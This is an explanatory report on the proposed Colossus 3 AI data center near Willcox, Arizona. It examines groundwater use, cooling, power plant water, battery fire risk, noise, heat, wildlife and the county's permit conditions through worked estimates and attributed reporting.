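The state's long-term goal is to halve the aquifer's annual loss to about 77,000 acre-feet by 2075. Its first plan would require most farms to cut their water use by 10% over 15 years, which would save about 16,000 acre-feet a year at 2022 levels. Western Water's *Willcox, Arizona groundwater plan targets 50% reduction by 2075* listed a public hearing for 16 November 2026. The department has been aiming to adopt the plan in January 2027 and have the requirements take effect in 2029.

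A new industrial user that needs more than a small well can buy or lease an existing industrial right. It can also buy farmland and convert the irrigation right, but the state then reduces the amount of water the right allows. If neither option is affordable and no town can supply the water, it can apply for a fixed-term permit. The rules therefore make it harder to start large-scale pumping but don't forbid it.

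### The Riverview settlement

The $11 million settlement that Mayes's office reached with the Riverview dairy in January gives an idea of what it takes to save a meaningful amount of water here. It requires Riverview to take 2,000 acres out of irrigation over 12 years, and it provides for replacing dry wells and supplying neighbors with water in the meantime, Tucson Daily Brief reports.

Farms in the basin use about 2.1 acre-feet per acre a year, judging by their total use in 2022 and the roughly 75,000 acres under irrigation. At that rate, retiring 2,000 acres would eventually save about 4,200 acre-feet a year, somewhat less than 3% of what the aquifer loses. The true saving would be smaller because some irrigation water seeps back into the aquifer.

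Even so, it would be at least 400 times what SpaceX expects the campus to use. At the town hall, a Willcox man asked why the dairy had caused no similar outcry. He had a good point about direct water use, but his comparison leaves out the water used by the power plants.

### How dry cooling works and what it costs

In a typical dry-cooled data center, the heat from the chips leaves the building like this:

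1. Coolant, usually treated water with additives, flows through a metal plate attached to each chip and warms up.
2. The warm coolant passes through a heat exchanger, where it heats a second loop of liquid without mixing with it.
3. Pumps send the second loop outside, to rows of finned coils that resemble car radiators.
4. Fans blow air across the coils. The air carries off the heat, and the cooler liquid flows back inside.

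The usual alternative to dry cooling is a cooling tower, which evaporates some of its water to remove heat. This works very well in dry desert air, but removing 6 GW of heat that way all year would take about 63,000 acre-feet of water. If all of it came from local wells, the aquifer's annual loss would rise by about 40%. By choosing dry cooling, SpaceX has avoided what would have been by far the campus's largest use of water.

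Cooling this way would require more electricity and equipment. Coils and fans can cool the liquid only to a little above the temperature of the outdoor air. Summer afternoons around Willcox are often in the mid-90s Fahrenheit, so the liquid might return to the building at 105 degrees or more. Many newer AI chips can run with coolant that warm, but other equipment may need cooler liquid. To provide it, SpaceX would need chillers, which are essentially large air conditioners and use much more power than fans. The air at Willcox's altitude of about 4,200 feet is also thinner than at sea level, so the fans would have to move more of it.

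As an illustration, if cooling took 3% of the campus's 6 GW on a mild day and 12% on a very hot afternoon, it would use 180 MW and 720 MW respectively. The higher figure exceeds the Apache plant's entire 605 MW. If the campus can't draw more than 6 GW, SpaceX would have to run fewer computers on hot afternoons to leave enough power for cooling. If it can, the extra demand would reach the grid when Arizona's air conditioners are also in heavy use.

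Dry cooling also needs many coils and fans. If one outdoor unit could remove 2 MW of heat, the campus would need about 3,000 of them. At an assumed $100 per kilowatt of heat, they would cost $600 million, a little over 1% of SpaceX's $50 billion. The equipment also takes up space, which helps explain why SpaceX wants permission to build it up to 80 feet high.

Some operators of dry systems spray water on the coils or wet the incoming air on the hottest days. County staff propose limiting routine water use to 15 acre-feet a year, according to Tucson Daily Brief. SpaceX could hardly do the same under that limit, because evaporative cooling at full load would use up a year's allowance in about two hours.

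### What the campus itself would use

SpaceX gives some of its water figures in gallons and others in acre-feet. The table puts them in the same units and compares them with the 206,000 acre-feet that leave the aquifer each year.

| Use | Acre-feet | Million gallons | Time in which that much leaves the aquifer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine use, SpaceX's estimate | 7–10 a year | 2.3–3.3 | 18–26 minutes |
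| Routine use, staff's proposed cap | 15 a year | 4.9 | 38 minutes |
| First fill of the cooling loops | 9–18, once | 3–6 | 23–47 minutes |
| One extra inch on 12,000 acres of orchards | 1,000 | 326 | About 43 hours |

The estimate of ten acre-feet a year for routine use is believable. That is about 8,900 gallons a day, or roughly nine gallons for each of the 1,000 permanent workers, which would cover drinking water, sinks and toilets but leave little for landscaping or a large kitchen. A cap of 15 acre-feet therefore gives SpaceX some slack without letting it change the cooling system. Routine use would be about the same as that of 20 to 30 households, too little to noticeably lower the water table across the basin.

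The orchard figure comes from the resident who told the supervisors that the basin would trap the campus's heat. Tucson Daily Brief reports that she calculated an extra inch of water on the pecan and pistachio orchards would take about 332 million gallons, very close to the figure in the table. She was apparently arguing that hotter air would make the trees need more water.

An extra inch of water use on every orchard looks too high. If all 6 GW of heat stayed in the basin and spread out evenly, it could evaporate at most about 0.6 inches of water a year, and wind would carry much of the heat away. The effect still deserves more attention than it has had, because even a tenth of an inch on all the orchards would come to 100 acre-feet, at least ten times the campus's routine use. Orchards close to the site could also receive more than an even share of the heat.

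SpaceX would prefer to fill the cooling loops with treated wastewater from Apache. Its other option is to truck in non-drinking water, possibly from outside the region. At 5,000 gallons a load, that would take 600 to 1,200 truckloads over the whole project. Crews would also have to top up the loops after leaks and repairs. If they replaced a tenth of the liquid each year, they would need another 1 to 2 acre-feet a year, which could still fit under the cap.

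### Water for construction

Construction could easily use more water than the finished campus. If crews kept 100 acres of bare ground damp by spraying a tenth of an inch of water on it 250 days a year, they would use about 210 acre-feet annually, more than the campus would routinely use in 20 years. Concrete would add less, since mixing it for one-foot-thick floors in all nine buildings would take roughly 17 acre-feet.

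SpaceX says construction water would come from Apache's treated wastewater or from other water brought to the site. Trucking in 210 acre-feet would take more than 50 loads every working day, at 5,000 gallons a load, so SpaceX would have a strong reason to find a source nearby. The 15 acre-foot cap applies to routine use and probably doesn't cover construction. The ban on new wells also may not stop a contractor from buying water from the owner of an existing well.

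Construction workers living in the basin would also use water. If there were 2,000 of them and each used 80 gallons a day, they would add about 180 acre-feet a year. That is tiny compared with what farms use, but it equals a fifth of what the basin's towns used in 2022. Willcox may need to check whether its wells and pipes can handle the extra demand.

### Water for the power plants

Grist reports that critics of the industry argue most of the water data centers consume is used by the power plants that supply them. This is almost certainly true for a dry-cooled campus. Many power plants boil water into steam to spin a turbine, then have to cool the steam back into water. Plants with cooling towers do this by evaporating more water, while dry-cooled plants use fans.

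The next table shows how much water different kinds of power plant would use to generate the 53 million megawatt-hours (MWh) a year that the campus would need at constant full load. The rates per MWh are rounded and typical of published estimates. A combined-cycle plant burns gas in one turbine and uses the leftover heat to make steam for another.

| Source of the power | Assumed gallons per MWh | First phase, 1.5 GW (acre-feet a year) | Full campus, 6 GW (acre-feet a year) |
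|---|---|---|---|
| Older steam plants with cooling towers | 700 | 28,000 | 113,000 |
| New combined-cycle gas plants with cooling towers | 200 | 8,100 | 32,000 |
| New combined-cycle gas plants with dry cooling | 2–5 | 80–200 | 320–800 |
| Solar panels, mainly for washing | 1–25 | 40–1,000 | 160–4,000 |

AEPCO would probably use a mixture of sources, so no single row is a forecast. Nobody is likely to build older-style steam plants for the campus, though AEPCO could keep its existing ones running longer. But the two rows for new gas plants differ by a factor of at least 40, and nothing SpaceX does on the campus could make up for choosing the wet design.

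If new plants with cooling towers supplied the whole campus and drew their water from wells in the basin, they would use about 32,000 acre-feet a year, twice what the state hopes to save by cutting farm use by 10%. The aquifer's annual loss would grow by about a fifth unless the owners offset the use by retiring farmland. Even the first phase would use nearly twice as much water as the Riverview settlement is likely to save.

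AEPCO could buy the campus's electricity from elsewhere in the West instead of generating it at wet-cooled plants near Willcox. That would move the water use to other places, some of which have more water to spare. Palo Verde, for example, is cooled with treated city wastewater. But SpaceX has talked about expanding the Apache station to more than 6 GW, and plants built there would most likely draw whatever water they needed from the Willcox aquifer.

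Fast-starting gas turbines, like those AEPCO planned to finance in 2022, make no steam and need little cooling. But some models inject water to reduce smog-forming emissions and can use tens of gallons per MWh. At 50 gallons per MWh, turbines supplying the full campus would use about 8,000 acre-feet a year. Residents therefore can't estimate water use just from knowing that the campus would run on gas turbines, even if the turbines don't need cooling towers.

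Dry cooling also makes a power plant more expensive to build and less productive in hot weather. If 6 GW of plants lost 5% to 10% of their output on the hottest afternoons, they would fall 300 to 600 MW short just when the campus's fans and chillers were working hardest. AEPCO would have to build extra capacity or ask SpaceX to use less power.

The state's new rules would make a large wet-cooled plant difficult but not impossible. At the basin's average rate of farm use, 32,000 acre-feet would irrigate about 15,000 acres, or a fifth of the irrigated land. AEPCO could buy farms and convert their water rights, but it would need more land than that because the state reduces the rights when they are converted. Total pumping might not rise much in that case, but the conversion would hurt the farm economy, and the aquifer would lose the irrigation water that now seeps back into it.

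Rules in the neighboring Douglas basin suggest what Willcox might require of large power plants. Steam and combined-cycle plants there must reuse the water in their cooling towers until its minerals are, on average over the year, 15 times as concentrated as at the start. This reduces waste, but cooling still evaporates water, so a plant could comply and still use thousands of acre-feet.

Grist also cites a report by Ceres, a nonprofit that works with investors on environmental risks. The report estimates that the water used to generate power for Arizona's data centers could quadruple to 14.5 billion gallons a year, or about 44,500 acre-feet. If wet-cooled gas plants supplied Colossus 3, they would use nearly three-quarters of that amount for this campus alone. This is a reason to treat the wet-cooled case as an upper limit for new plants and to settle the cooling design early.

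### What Apache uses now, and where its wastewater comes from

The state's estimate of 11,268 acre-feet for industry in 2022 includes power generation, dairies, feedlots, mines and other businesses, so Apache's share must be smaller. The plant generates about 2.4 million MWh a year. If most of that comes from older steam units with cooling towers, Apache probably uses around 5,000 acre-feet a year. This rough estimate would be too high if the plant's gas turbines generate much of the power.

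AEPCO should know the real figure, because industrial users in the basin had to file their first annual water reports, covering 2025, with the state by 31 March 2026. County planners could ask AEPCO for its report before the vote.

Apache's wastewater is very probably groundwater that the plant has used, since the basin has almost no other supply. Whether reusing it would harm the aquifer depends on what AEPCO does with it now. If AEPCO sends it to ponds where it evaporates, SpaceX could take it without extra pumping. But if the plant cleans and reuses it, AEPCO would have to replace whatever SpaceX took, most likely by pumping more groundwater.

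The wastewater may also be too salty for the cooling loops without further treatment, because minerals build up as water evaporates in a cooling tower. SpaceX could purify it, but would need to start with more than 3 to 6 million gallons and dispose of the concentrated salt water left over. Less wastewater may be available if AEPCO retires its coal units on schedule, before most of the campus would be ready.

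County staff would allow treated wastewater for cooling while banning groundwater. This makes sense if the wastewater would otherwise evaporate, but the permit needs to define "treated wastewater." Arizona law uses "effluent" for water that has gone through a sanitary sewer and a treatment plant, which probably doesn't describe water from a cooling tower. Without a definition, SpaceX and its opponents could dispute whether groundwater that has already been used still counts as groundwater.

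### How much Willcox's request would cost

Willcox has asked SpaceX to offset its water use twice over, which SpaceX could easily do for the campus's routine use. That use is 7 to 10 acre-feet a year, so SpaceX would have to offset 14 to 20 acre-feet, the amount used by 7 to 10 acres of average farmland. Even at the 15 acre-foot cap, it would need to retire only about 14 acres. Offsetting the first fill would mean leaving another 9 to 18 acres unwatered for one year.

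How much the city's request would require of SpaceX depends more on whether "its water use" includes the power plants than on the word "twice." If it does, offsetting 32,000 acre-feet twice over would mean retiring about 31,000 acres, or two-fifths of the irrigated land in the basin. With dry-cooled gas plants, that would fall to about 300 to 800 acres. If SpaceX counted only water used on the campus, it could agree to the request at almost no cost.

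The savings should also last as long as the campus does. A farmer whom SpaceX pays to leave a field dry for one summer could water it again the next year. A lasting offset would have to retire the irrigation right, preferably close to the site, where reduced pumping would help neighboring wells the most. Paying farmers who were going to stop irrigating anyway wouldn't save any water.

### What would settle the matter

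The county can't enforce a cap on the campus's water use without measuring that use, which mostly means metering. SpaceX would need separate meters for drinking water, the cooling loops and construction. It would also need to record every truckload, since a meter on a local pipe would miss water that arrives by road. If the readings were published monthly, neighbors could quickly see whether the campus had started to evaporate water for cooling. Metering would not settle how the county would enforce the cap.

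AEPCO could settle the source of the first fill with a letter. The letter would need to state how much wastewater the plant has, where it came from, what happens to it now, and whether giving some to SpaceX would lead to more pumping. If SpaceX plans to truck water in instead, it could name the supplier and the source basin. The same information about construction water would be more useful, because construction would probably use much more water than the first fill.

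The cooling design of any new power plant matters most, but the county's permit wouldn't decide it. The cooperatives and SpaceX could use their power contract to require dry cooling at any new steam or combined-cycle plant in the Willcox basin that serves the campus. Even if that added 5% to the estimated $12.5 billion cost of 6 GW of gas plants, the extra $600 million or so would be small compared with the cost of the rest of the project. Without such a clause, residents might not learn how a plant would be cooled until AEPCO applied for a state siting certificate or a groundwater right, which could be long after the campus had its permit.

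## Effects on neighbors, wildlife and emergency services

People living within a few miles of the site would probably notice the construction most, because SpaceX wants to build day and night. Once the campus was running, they might hear its fans and batteries after dark. The waste heat could warm the air close to the site by a few degrees, but it would hardly change the basin's average temperature. A serious battery fire is unlikely in any one year, but local firefighters could not handle one alone.

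### How a grid battery burns

A fire in a large lithium-ion battery usually begins in a single cell:

1. A manufacturing defect, a coolant leak or an electrical fault makes the cell overheat.
2. Chemical reactions inside the cell start to produce heat faster than it can escape. Engineers call this thermal runaway.
3. The cell releases toxic, flammable gas, which can burn at once or build up and explode.
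4. The heat sets off neighboring cells.

Smothering a battery fire doesn't work well, because the cells make their own heat. Crews usually let the burning unit burn out and spray water on the units around it. Gas can also build up and explode, as it did in 2019 inside a small grid battery in Surprise, near Phoenix, seriously injuring four firefighters.

On 12 November SpaceX's representatives told the county's emergency planning committee that the campus would use Megapacks, container-sized batteries made by Tesla, which Musk also runs. The units would meet a national fire code for battery installations. One representative said the spacing would make it "impossible" for fire to spread between battery modules, Tucson Daily Brief reported.

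In 2021, a Tesla Megapack caught fire during testing at a battery plant in Victoria, Australia. Winds of roughly 25 to 35 mph pushed the flames onto the roof of the next unit, which also burned. Tesla changed the design afterward. The committee's chair said 60 mph winds are not uncommon in this part of the valley.

Still, 210 of the 212 Megapacks in Victoria survived. When one caught fire at Moss Landing, California, in 2022, none of the other 255 burned, although authorities closed the coastal highway for most of a day. In January 2025, a much larger fire at another company's battery next door forced more than 1,000 people to leave their homes. That battery had older, nickel-based cells packed into a building. Megapacks stand outdoors, and newer ones mostly use cells that release less heat, so a fire at Colossus 3 would more likely involve one or two units than thousands.

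But storing 24 GWh would take roughly 5,000 to 6,000 units, since Tesla's recent models hold about 4 to 5 megawatt-hours each. If an average of one in 10,000 caught fire each year, a rate chosen only for illustration, the campus would have a fire about every two years.

One resident told the committee that the application showed 2,520 battery units on 17 acres, and doubted that the numbers added up. That many Megapacks would store at most about 13 GWh, which is too little for the whole battery, though the drawing may have shown only part of it. Each unit covers about 160 square feet and would have only about 290 square feet of ground. SpaceX has since replaced the application, but its claim about fire depends on the spacing between units, so the county needs a current layout and a fire model that tests that layout in a 60 mph wind.

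### Who would respond

The nearest fire district, Sunsites-Pearce, begins about 3 miles south of the site. The committee's chair knew of no agency in the county that could fight a runaway battery fire alone. As for SpaceX's assurance, he said, "That's why firefighters and police officers exist is for the impossible." The committee made six recommendations:

- a study of what local first responders can handle
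- more information about the batteries
- an emergency plan for the hazards of this particular site
- a subscription agreement, under which SpaceX would pay the local fire district to respond
- access for the committee to visit the site
- access for the committee and the fire department to learn the layout and train there

At the meeting, SpaceX's representative said the company would supply its own firefighting and medical staff and equipment, and would welcome agreements with fire districts. In its letter of 24 November, SpaceX offered to carry out all six recommendations. The updated application is less specific. According to Tucson Daily Brief, SpaceX proposes in it to pay a fire district, provide a crew, "or both."

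Having both would be much better than having either alone. SpaceX estimated that it would need 20 to 30 firefighters. With three rotating shifts, 7 to 10 would be on duty at a time, enough to staff about two fire engines. They could probably protect the units around one burning Megapack, but a second emergency in an 11-acre computing building would leave them badly short of people. A district without special training or equipment would struggle with the Megapack fire alone.

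Levi Garner, the Sunsites-Pearce fire chief, wants a signed contract with local agencies before the county issues any building permits. He also asked for water tenders and possibly a ladder truck. Supervisor Frank Antenori had earlier suggested asking data center developers to help buy hazardous-materials trucks, according to CALÓ News. A few trucks would cost very little compared with a $50 billion project, but a small district would also have to staff and maintain them.

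Garner, whose district also runs the local ambulances, considers construction the riskiest phase. At the average American rate for construction, 5,500 workers would have about 125 recordable injuries a year. Most would be minor, but an emergency room nurse told the committee that the hospitals in Willcox and Benson have limited capacity for trauma and that the nearest top-level trauma center is about 50 miles away by air. SpaceX expects to have about 10 medical workers on site during construction, enough for two or three at a time around the clock.

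Tucson Daily Brief reports that county staff want SpaceX's fire crew in place before the first batteries are switched on. Having the crew there when the first batteries arrive would be safer, because manufacturers normally ship them partly charged and a damaged one can burn without being connected.

The emergency plan may not be ready by April, when SpaceX plans to start. The committee's chair thought it would take at least six months and realistically a year, partly because the committee usually pays a contractor from grants and has none available. SpaceX's representatives agreed to pay for a study of the project's effects on the county, which could speed up the plan if the contractor began now.

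The committee may also have trouble getting information. Its power to inspect a site comes from federal rules on reportable chemicals, and SpaceX's representative said there is "not technically any hazmat on the site." The main chemical would be propylene glycol, an antifreeze for the sealed cooling loops. The chair believed it was reportable. The federal threshold for most hazardous chemicals is 10,000 pounds, or about 1,200 gallons of glycol. The loops would hold millions of gallons of liquid, so reporting probably depends on whether the glycol and the batteries count as hazardous, not on the amount. SpaceX could avoid the dispute by giving the committee a permanent written right of access.

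### Noise

A speaker who said she works as an environmental noise analyst told the committee that each Megapack produces about 90 decibels of sound power, which is a measure of the total sound a machine gives off. The noise level for a neighbor depends on the distance and on how many machines are running.

Each tenfold increase in the number of machines adds 10 decibels, so 5,000 Megapacks would produce about 127 decibels. Over open ground, the spreading of the sound alone would reduce that to about 55 decibels at one mile and 49 at two. The air and soil would absorb some of the remaining sound, rows of batteries would block some of it, and the units would rarely all run their fans at full speed, so the real level could easily be 10 decibels lower.

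But this leaves out the equipment that cools the computers. If 3,000 outdoor cooling units each produced 95 decibels of sound power, their combined noise would be about 58 decibels a mile away before the same reductions, louder than all the batteries. They would also run all night, when a quiet rural area might otherwise be at 30 decibels or less. The change would be smaller at homes near the Apache plant, where people already hear some industrial noise.

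For comparison, Divide County, North Dakota, limits continuous data center noise to 50 decibels by day and 45 at night, according to the AI Now Institute's *Set Permissible Noise Levels*. The institute, which campaigns for tighter limits, also cites levels of up to 92 decibels around data centers, loud enough to damage hearing over a workday. That is the noise near the machines, not at a house two miles away.

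Cochise County's rules are less specific. McLachlan's summary for the supervisors lists a noise analysis "when warranted," screening for cooling equipment and limits on when operators may test generators, but no maximum decibel level. A 6 GW campus surely warrants the analysis. It should cover the 30 November layout, with every fan and battery running on a still night, and predict the noise level at each nearby home. SpaceX could check the noise model against measurements of the cooling equipment it already runs in the Memphis area.

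### Construction around the clock

The county's normal schedule for data centers allows 65 hours of construction a week. SpaceX is asking to work all 168 hours, and staff would grant the request but limit blasting and pile driving to the daytime. In theory, the longer hours could cut the construction time by more than half. Neighbors would have fewer years of disturbance but no quiet nights or weekends until the work ended, so those within earshot might reasonably prefer the slower schedule.

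Staff concluded that dust and noise, especially during construction, are "incapable of being fully mitigated" on a project this large. They found that SpaceX partly meets the criterion for effects on neighbors. But in a March draft of the data center rules, Cochise County (2026) called for construction that "prevents nuisance impacts to surrounding properties," naming dust, noise, traffic hazards and stray light. Given the staff's finding, the project can comply with that draft rule only if the remaining effects are too small to be a nuisance. The commission should ask staff why they think the effects would be that small.

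Construction dust could be severe. As a rule of thumb, the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency estimates that heavy construction raises about 1.2 tons of dust per acre per month, so active work on 100 acres would raise about 120 tons a month. Regular watering might halve that, though a strong wind can lift dust from ground watered hours earlier. The soil in southern Arizona can also carry the fungus that causes valley fever, a lung infection. Monitors at the edge of the site would show whether SpaceX's dust plan worked.

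Night work also needs bright lights. In an early draft of its rules, Cochise County (2026) asked data centers to limit glare and "sky glow on adjacent properties." Shielded lamps aimed at the ground would help a lot, but the work site would still be lit. The glow could also affect a major observatory on Mount Graham, about 45 miles to the north.

Traffic would depend heavily on shifts and buses. At an average of 1.5 people per vehicle, 5,500 workers would arrive in about 3,700 vehicles. One lane of a two-lane highway such as U.S. 191 can carry perhaps 1,700 vehicles an hour, so a single shift coming from one direction would fill the lane for more than two hours. Splitting the workers into equal day and night shifts would halve the peak.

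Workers' parking would be across the highway from the computing buildings, so thousands of people would also have to cross at each shift change, by bus, by bridge or through traffic.

The committee's chair said this highway is the only way in and out of the area. A sheriff's office representative worried about having enough staff to direct traffic and evacuate people if hazardous materials were involved. County staff treated two of their ten criteria as not applicable because the state handles the highway, but the state's review of SpaceX's entrance may not cover an evacuation. SpaceX has offered to pay for an independent traffic review, which should cover the scenario of a battery fire at shift change with smoke across the road.

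### Would the basin trap the heat?

In February the Cochise County (2026) slides on data centers listed "heat island effects" among the possible impacts. Nearly all of the campus's electricity would end up as heat, whatever cooling system SpaceX used. How much that matters depends on how far the heat spreads:

| Area | Heat from 6 GW (watts per square meter) |
|---|---|
| Northern property, 797 acres | 1,860 |
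| Whole site, 1,351 acres | 1,100 |
| Everything within 5 miles | 30 |
| Willcox basin, 1,900 square miles | 1.2 |

Averaged over its area, the site would give off heat day and night at about the rate that noon sunlight delivers it, which is about 1,000 watts per square meter. Sunlight in southern Arizona averages about 240 watts per square meter over days, nights and seasons. Spread over the entire basin, the campus's heat would add only half a percent to that average.

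During the day, wind and rising air would carry most of the heat away. If a 10 mph wind mixed the heat through the lowest 1,600 feet of air, the air just downwind of the campus would be about 2.5 degrees Fahrenheit warmer. The effect would fade as the warm air spread out.

The resident who warned the supervisors about trapped heat was talking about cold, still nights. The ground cools quickly after sunset, and a layer of cold air settles in the basin, with warmer air above and mountains on the sides. If this layer were 330 feet deep and held all the heat the campus would give off in ten hours, it would warm by less than one degree with the heat spread across the basin. If all the heat stayed within 5 miles of the campus, the air there would warm by about 18 degrees.

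The second result is very unlikely, because hot air rises. A standard plume formula suggests that on a calm, clear night, the heat from just one of the nine buildings could rise roughly 1,000 feet, well above the cold layer. Heat from fans spread over many acres would mix with more cool air and rise less, so some of it would probably stay near the ground. The resident was right that the basin can hold warmth, but most of the campus's heat would probably escape it.

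Even a few degrees of warming could affect nearby orchards. Warmer nights would reduce frost damage, but pecan and pistachio trees need enough winter cold to produce well the next year.

New power plants might add almost as much heat as the campus. If AEPCO generated all 6 GW next to the campus in efficient gas plants, the plants would release about 5 GW of waste heat. Solar or wind power from elsewhere would avoid that.

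Riley Trettel's remark about getting the heat into the environment is accurate but doesn't answer the resident. A weather model that includes the mountains could provide an answer, especially if it simulated several still winter nights. Temperature readings around other Arizona data centers would help check the model but couldn't replace it, because those centers are much smaller.

### Sandhill cranes and other birds

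In 2023, before SpaceX applied, the Arizona Game and Fish Department commented on a solar and battery project on AEPCO land near the Apache plant. In its letter, included with McLachlan (2023), *SU 23-26 (Cochise Stronghold Solar) Application for a Special Use Authorization*, the department wrote that sandhill cranes use the Willcox Playa from October to March and fly between their roosts and feeding grounds several times a day.

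Power lines are dangerous to cranes on those flights because the birds are large, can't turn quickly, and in poor light may not see a wire until it is too late to avoid it. For Colossus 3, the department recommends burying new lines where possible and avoiding construction from October through March. County staff included neither recommendation in their conditions, which would require consultation with the department and surveys before digging.

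The campus will eventually need new power lines, according to Davis in *SpaceX data center near Willcox eyes solar, wind power, utility executive says*. The article also reports a utility executive's view that most of the power would come from solar and wind. If so, much of it would probably have to travel a long way, which could mean more power lines near the playa. Gas plants at Apache would need fewer long lines but would produce more heat and local pollution.

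Burying all the power lines would be very expensive. If the campus needed 15 lines of 230 kilovolts and burying each one added $10 million per mile, the added cost would be $150 million a mile, and 24 miles would use up all of the $3.6 billion that SpaceX has offered for the grid. It would make more sense to bury the stretches that cross the main flight paths and route the rest away from the playa.

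For lines that stay overhead, the department's 2023 letter recommended tags that make wires easier to see by day and near-ultraviolet lights for the night. It cited a 2019 trial in which Dwyer and colleagues found that such lights cut crane collisions by 98%. This is strong evidence that the lights can work, but the trial covered only one line, and utilities would need to maintain the lights for decades on every dangerous stretch.

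A winter break in construction would be harder for SpaceX to accept. It would rule out half of every year and could roughly double the time outdoor work takes. SpaceX wants to start in April, just after the cranes leave, so the first conflict would come in October. The county could allow indoor work through the winter and restrict pile driving, line work and bright lights near the playa. It could also keep the loudest jobs away from dawn and dusk, when many cranes fly to or from their roosts.

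The cranes already winter near a working power plant, so they evidently tolerate some steady noise and activity. This is mildly reassuring about a finished campus, but much less so about thousands of workers, night lighting and construction equipment.

*SpaceX data center could disrupt famous Arizona birding area* (Davis, 2026) describes the project as more of a concern for shorebirds that winter in the area than for the playa's better-known winter birds. Many shorebirds feed in shallow water and mud, which are scarce in this basin. If any of Apache's wastewater now reaches ponds that shorebirds use, sending it to SpaceX could dry up some of their habitat. AEPCO should be able to say whether the wastewater reaches those ponds.

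Game and Fish also asked the solar developers to look for burrowing owls, leave floodplains open so animals could cross, and count dead and injured birds after construction. It warned that several projects together might do more harm than any one alone. That warning is more pressing now that the solar plant is running and a much bigger project is proposed nearby.

Biologists still need to map where cranes and shorebirds fly, roost and feed around the proposed buildings and power lines. They would have to do the fieldwork this winter to get a full picture before construction, because the birds leave in March. If they wait until after the county issues a permit, next winter's survey would record birds already living beside a construction site.

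### Fort Huachuca's test range

The Army uses the range around the site to test electronic equipment and train people with it. This work needs low radio interference, because stray signals can hide the ones engineers are trying to measure. Mountains help block transmissions from outside the Army's range, but not those from inside it.

A large battery system could be such a source. Batteries supply direct current and the grid uses alternating current, so electronic switches convert one to the other. These switches turn on and off thousands of times a second and can emit radio noise if their filters and shielding are poor. The campus would have thousands of these converters, as well as power supplies for a very large number of computers. Equipment that meets ordinary interference limits might still be too noisy for a military test.

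Fort Huachuca wants a Defense Department review that would also cover where the batteries come from, Tucson Daily Brief reports. The likely worry is that foreign-made parts could contain hidden ways to collect information or shut equipment down. Congress has barred the department from buying batteries from six Chinese companies, starting in October 2027. One of them, CATL, has supplied cells to Tesla. The ban doesn't apply to private buyers such as SpaceX, but it helps explain why the Army would ask about the batteries' origin.

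SpaceX may be able to address the post's concerns before the first building permit, as it promised, if the review is quick. When the county sent the neighboring solar and battery project to the Defense Department in 2023, a department official wrote that federal law allowed 50 days for an informal review and that most took about four weeks. Within that limit, a review that began when SpaceX's subsidiary filed its application on 30 October would have ended by 19 December, ten days after the hearing.

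The review that Fort Huachuca wants may take longer. In 2023 the official asked about the height and reflectiveness of the solar panels, the height of the power poles and the voltage of the line. Those questions don't cover radio noise or the origin of batteries, so the Army can learn little about Colossus 3 from the solar project's review. SpaceX could help by listing the suppliers of its cells and control electronics. It could also let Army engineers measure the radio noise around its computers and batteries in the Memphis area before anyone installs similar equipment on the range.

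## Which promises would bind SpaceX, and which approvals come later

If the commission adopts county staff's proposed conditions, the permit would bind SpaceX to its main promises about water on the campus and to several fire safety requirements. It would not bind the company to anything it has said about electric bills, payments to cooperative members or jobs. Some of those promises could still become enforceable through contracts that nobody has signed yet. The county could still delay construction after a yes vote, but it would have given up most of its power to reject the location.

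### The county's rules for data centers

The supervisors adopted the rules on 7 April as Ordinance 26-09, according to K101's *Cochise County Sets Ground Rules as Data Center Debate Continues*. The text the commission endorsed in March, *Exhibit A* (2026), requires a developer to show that utilities can serve the site "without adversely impacting existing users." The developer can't use drinking water for routine cooling unless other water is unavailable or impractical. If no fire district covers the site, the developer must explain who would respond to an emergency and how long they would take. Transmission lines, substations and other off-site work need separate approval.

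The March text sets no limits on a data center's power, water use or noise, so any limits would depend almost entirely on the conditions the commission attaches to each permit.

The rules are also weak on what happens when a data center closes. Under the March text, the county can declare a data center abandoned after a year without operation, and only then must the owner decommission it. Decommissioning "may include" removing unused or unsafe structures, and the county can let the owner reuse the buildings instead. Supervisor Kathleen Gomez described a stricter requirement on 1 December, saying that an operator that shuts down must remove everything at its own cost, Tucson Daily Brief reported.

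The county can demand a bond or similar guarantee with the permit only if something about the site makes it unusually risky or expensive to close. Thousands of batteries on sinking ground would seem to qualify, but Tucson Daily Brief's account of the staff conditions mentions no such guarantee. The county is stricter with solar plants, whose owners must update their financial guarantees every five years. At a February work session, Supervisor Frank Antenori wanted solar bonds to cover the full cleanup cost from the first day, according to Cochise County Board of Supervisors minutes (2026).

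Cochise County asks for a data center's decommissioning plan with the building permit application, which comes after the commission votes. A local official interviewed for *Before Breaking Ground*, a Federation of American Scientists guide for local governments, advised approving the plan and the data center together. The guide also describes the enforcement terms in most data center agreements and ordinances as theoretical so far.

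### The limit of 200 to 400 megawatts

The resident who accused the supervisors of breaking their word said they had promised to amend the rules with residents' input and to limit new data centers to 200–400 MW.

The first claim has some support. The day after the board adopted the rules, Antenori wrote in a press release that there would be public work sessions and "time to add things into this, with input from both sides," CALÓ News reported. The board held a session on possible amendments on 25 August. It discussed treating "hyperscale" data centers, which it defined as those of 5 MW or more, differently from smaller ones, according to a summary in Govly's *20260825 Work Session Zoning Ordinance Text Amendments Data Centers* (2026). Colossus 3 would be 1,200 times that minimum.

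There is less evidence for the second claim. The March text has no such cap, and SpaceX has asked for exceptions on height, land coverage and construction hours but not on power, where it would need one if a cap existed. The examples that staff showed in February ranged up to about 450 MW, so residents may have mistaken a supervisor's description of the sizes the county expected for a promise. Even if a supervisor did promise a limit, a spoken assurance would not bind the commission.

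The county also had less time than it expected. In April, Antenori thought the first application would arrive by 2028, but SpaceX's subsidiary filed less than seven months later.

### The exceptions and the staff's scoring

County staff can relax height and coverage limits on individual lots by up to 25% on their own authority, according to Zoneomics' *Cochise County Unincorporated City Zoning Code*, an unofficial copy of the code. SpaceX wants to be allowed cooling equipment up to 80 feet tall, where the limit is 30, and to cover twice the usual share of the land. The commission can allow these larger changes if it finds they would not harm public health, safety or general welfare.

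It doesn't have to treat the three requests alike. SpaceX could hardly build a dry-cooled campus of this size without a lot of large outdoor equipment, but it could build the same campus in ordinary working hours if it accepted a later opening. (The March text also allows construction on Saturdays, while Tucson Daily Brief gives the current rule as weekdays only.)

Staff judged the whole request against ten factors in the code. They found that SpaceX partly meets two, the one on site standards, because of the exceptions, and the one on effects such as dust and noise. Two factors on roads don't apply, since the state runs the highway. By elimination, the six that SpaceX meets should be these:

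- consistency with county plans
- the purpose of the zoning district
- adequate services and infrastructure
- public input
- hazardous materials
- water conservation

"Adequate services" is the surprising one because the cooperatives have no contract to supply the power and no fire district covers the land. Staff presumably expect their conditions to fill those gaps before the campus opens.

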